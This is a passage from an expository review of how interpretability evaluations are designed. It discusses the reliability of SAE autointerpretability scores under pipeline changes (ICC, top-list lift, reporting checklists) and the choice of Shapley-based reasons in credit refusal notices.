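Some of the disagreement comes from the cut-off. The first measure gives a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers called an explanation faithful if it scored in the top quarter for its data set. On ECQA, an average of 104 out of 310 explanations were faithful only by the first measure and 46 only by the second. (The 104 are more than a quarter of the total, perhaps because many explanations tied at the cut-off.) Because the first measure accepted 58 more explanations than the second, at least 58 of the 150 disagreements were unavoidable. On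 GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, at least 109 of 129 were unavoidable for the same reason. A different cut-off could have given a very different disagreement rate, so the 48% figure does not show how differently the two measures rank explanations.

The choice of measure still affected a model's accuracy when the researchers used each measure to select faithful explanations as examples for the model's prompt. On the mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower with explanations selected by the first measure than with randomly selected ones, and 40.5 points lower with explanations selected by the second.

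### How the pipeline affects autointerpretability scores

Autointerpretability scores involve more choices, including which texts to use and which model writes the descriptions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices matter. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 latents in each experiment.

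They computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the description. Purity is high if the latent is most active on the passages that clearly express the concept.

Each experiment changed one part of the pipeline:

- The texts came from the Pile (the collection used to train the SAEs), C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
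- The draw was one of five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activate a latent most.
- The describer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- The wording was the original description or one of three paraphrases.

To measure reliability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

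The variance within latents is how much a latent's score changes between runs. The ICC is 1 if every latent keeps its score. It is near 0 if two scores for the same latent are no more alike than scores for different latents, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The researchers call values under 0.50 poor and values of 0.75 or higher good.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
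|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Texts | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Describer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Describer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Wording | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

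Paraphrasing a description changed the scores little except in fuzzing, although Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which may have kept the differences small. Changing the texts or the draw made every score unreliable. One Pythia latent received almost the same description in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Its detection score was 0.650 every time. Researchers therefore can't check reliability just by comparing the descriptions.

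A low ICC across different texts is not always a fault, because a latent that responds to programming terms may be clear in code and obscure in an encyclopedia. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that such differences between types of text do not explain the instability between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text.

### Pipeline choices and SAE architecture

Many papers use these scores to argue that one SAE design is easier to interpret than another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared three designs and estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in scores. The design accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores on Apertus, and for at most 3% with every other combination of score and model. The choice of texts accounted for 23% to 60%, and the draw for 8% to 63%. Some percentages in the paper's discussion differ from those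 in its table. For example, the draw's share for simulation on Pythia is 59% in one and 50% in the other. In both, however, the pipeline accounts for more of the variation than the design.

The share for design may be small because the scores are too noisy to show real differences, or because the three designs are about equally interpretable. In a direct comparison on Pythia, the largest gap between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations, on simulation, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

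A comparison of designs may still be reliable when the scores for single latents are not, because it uses averages, in which many of the errors cancel out. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws, but the average simulation score ranged from −0.124 to 0.522. If each of the 239 latents gets its own random passages, chance should move the average by only about 0.02. Something that affected all the latents at once probably also changed between the draws, so the experiment may overstate how much the random choice of passages matters.

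The low reliability found for fuzzing also needs to be interpreted with caution. Fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged between 0.53 and 0.57 in all conditions, where 0.5 is chance, so the latents' scores were close together. A narrower spread lowers the ICC even when the error is the same size. Suppose a latent's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. If the latents' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.80. If their standard deviation is 0.03, the ICC is 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0025) = 0.26. In the fuzzing tests that Chen examined, the judges did far better than chance, though with different language models and examples, so low reliability in one version of fuzzing may not carry over to another.

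The version of simulation in van der Ben and colleagues' study of comparability is itself hard to compare with others. They define the score as a prediction for every token, as in OpenAI's original method, but in the prompt they print, they ask the judge for one number per text. Predicting which texts activate a latent is a different task from predicting where in a text it is active.

### Unstable top rankings

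Researchers often pick out the latents with the highest scores, for instance to steer a model or to inspect them by hand. To see whether the same latents come out on top each time, van der Ben and colleagues compared the top k latents from two runs, A and B:

J = (number of latents in both lists) / (number of latents in at least one list)

They divided J by the value expected from random lists, k/(2N − k), where N is the number of latents. The result, called lift, is 1 if the lists overlap as much as random ones would.

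With 239 latents, two random top tens share 0.4 latents on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the top tens from different draws overlapped by about that much or less. The lift for simulation between the Pile and C4 was 0.68. But with paraphrased descriptions, the lift for simulation and detection on Apertus was over 40, so about nine of the ten latents were the same.

A developer who picks the ten best latents from one draw could get an almost completely different ten from the next draw. The average score does not show this, because it can stay the same while the ranking of the latents changes.

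### Protocols, checklists and shared baselines

The most direct remedy is a fixed protocol. For word intrusion, it would specify the number of words, the rule for choosing intruders, the number of judges and the scoring. The adjustment for guessing would then hardly be needed.

Where protocols differ, papers can at least report what they did. van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for autointerpretability studies:

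- the name, size and subject matter of the texts
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the model that wrote the descriptions
- at least one measure of stability

The list should also include the model and prompt used to judge the descriptions, because results can depend on the judge. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the judge constant, but in the sentence intrusion study, Llama 3.1 8B found far fewer intruders than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the same reason, a paper on word intrusion should report who the judges were and whether they could decline to answer.

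van der Ben and colleagues also recommend a stability check before anyone interprets a difference in scores. Researchers repeat the evaluation with only one factor changed, preferably the draw because it is the cheapest. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift of the top list is at least 2. The second threshold is far too low for short lists. With 239 latents and a top ten, a lift of 2 means that two runs have on average fewer than one latent in common. It would be more informative to report how many of the ten latents reappear.

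Shared baselines help readers interpret a score from an unfamiliar version of a test. Random highlights are one such baseline for deletion scores, and descriptions of the wrong latent are one for autointerpretability scores. Researchers who alter a test can also run the original version on one of their models to show how much of a difference from earlier results comes from the test. Subramanian and colleagues ran their version of word intrusion on older embeddings as well as their own, so their comparison is informative even though their 68% is not directly comparable to a topic model's score.

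### The case for different measures

A fixed protocol makes results comparable, but it can keep a flawed test in use. If everyone had kept using Neuronpedia's cropped passages, all their fuzzing scores would have had the same flaw. Some changes are improvements, such as matching the intruder's frequency to that of the other words. A single standard score is also easier to exploit, as Hsia and colleagues showed with ERASER.

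Shanklin and colleagues make the stronger argument that different uses require different measures. They examine a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a credit refusal notice. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in the model's score among the factors using Shapley values, and selects the factors with the largest shares.

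The choice of reference profile depends partly on the setting. The bank has to explain in its notice why it refused the application instead of approving it, and the official guidance gives the example of comparing applicants with those at or just above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference near that threshold. The bank's researchers illustrated their procedure with a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of every factor, although their method would also allow a reference near the threshold.

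The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the model's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. Shapley values give credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice that lists the two largest factors names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

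Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but cause another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one does not remove the penalty. Neither factor would appear in the notice, although together they caused the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues ask researchers to report their choices and justify them by how the explanation will be used, but do not offer a rule for all such cases.

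### Whether the two positions are compatible

Standard protocols and purpose-built measures are largely compatible, because many of the differences between papers have nothing to do with purpose. For example, no use of word embeddings requires a majority vote of three judges rather than an average over eight, and no use of SAEs depends on which ten of a latent's top 100 passages were sampled. Researchers can standardise such details, or average over them, without giving up anything users need.

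Other choices depend on what the explanation is for. A tool for philosophers needs judges who know philosophy, and a lender needs a reference profile that matches its approval standard. For these choices, the three components that Shanklin and colleagues identify could serve as a checklist. Researchers would state which altered inputs they used, which response they counted as a success and how they combined the results, and give a reason for each.

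Some choices could belong to either group. If a developer claims that a latent is easy to interpret in general, a lower score on Wikipedia counts against the claim. If the claim is only about code, the drop is irrelevant, and the developer should test on several collections of code instead. The developer has to state the claim first because it determines which conditions should leave the score unchanged.

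When two uses require different measures, a common protocol cannot produce a single ranking. Someone who wants to know which word is enough for the prediction should choose a, while someone who wants to know which word's removal would weaken the prediction most should choose b. A paper can report both scores but should not average them unless it states the average's purpose.
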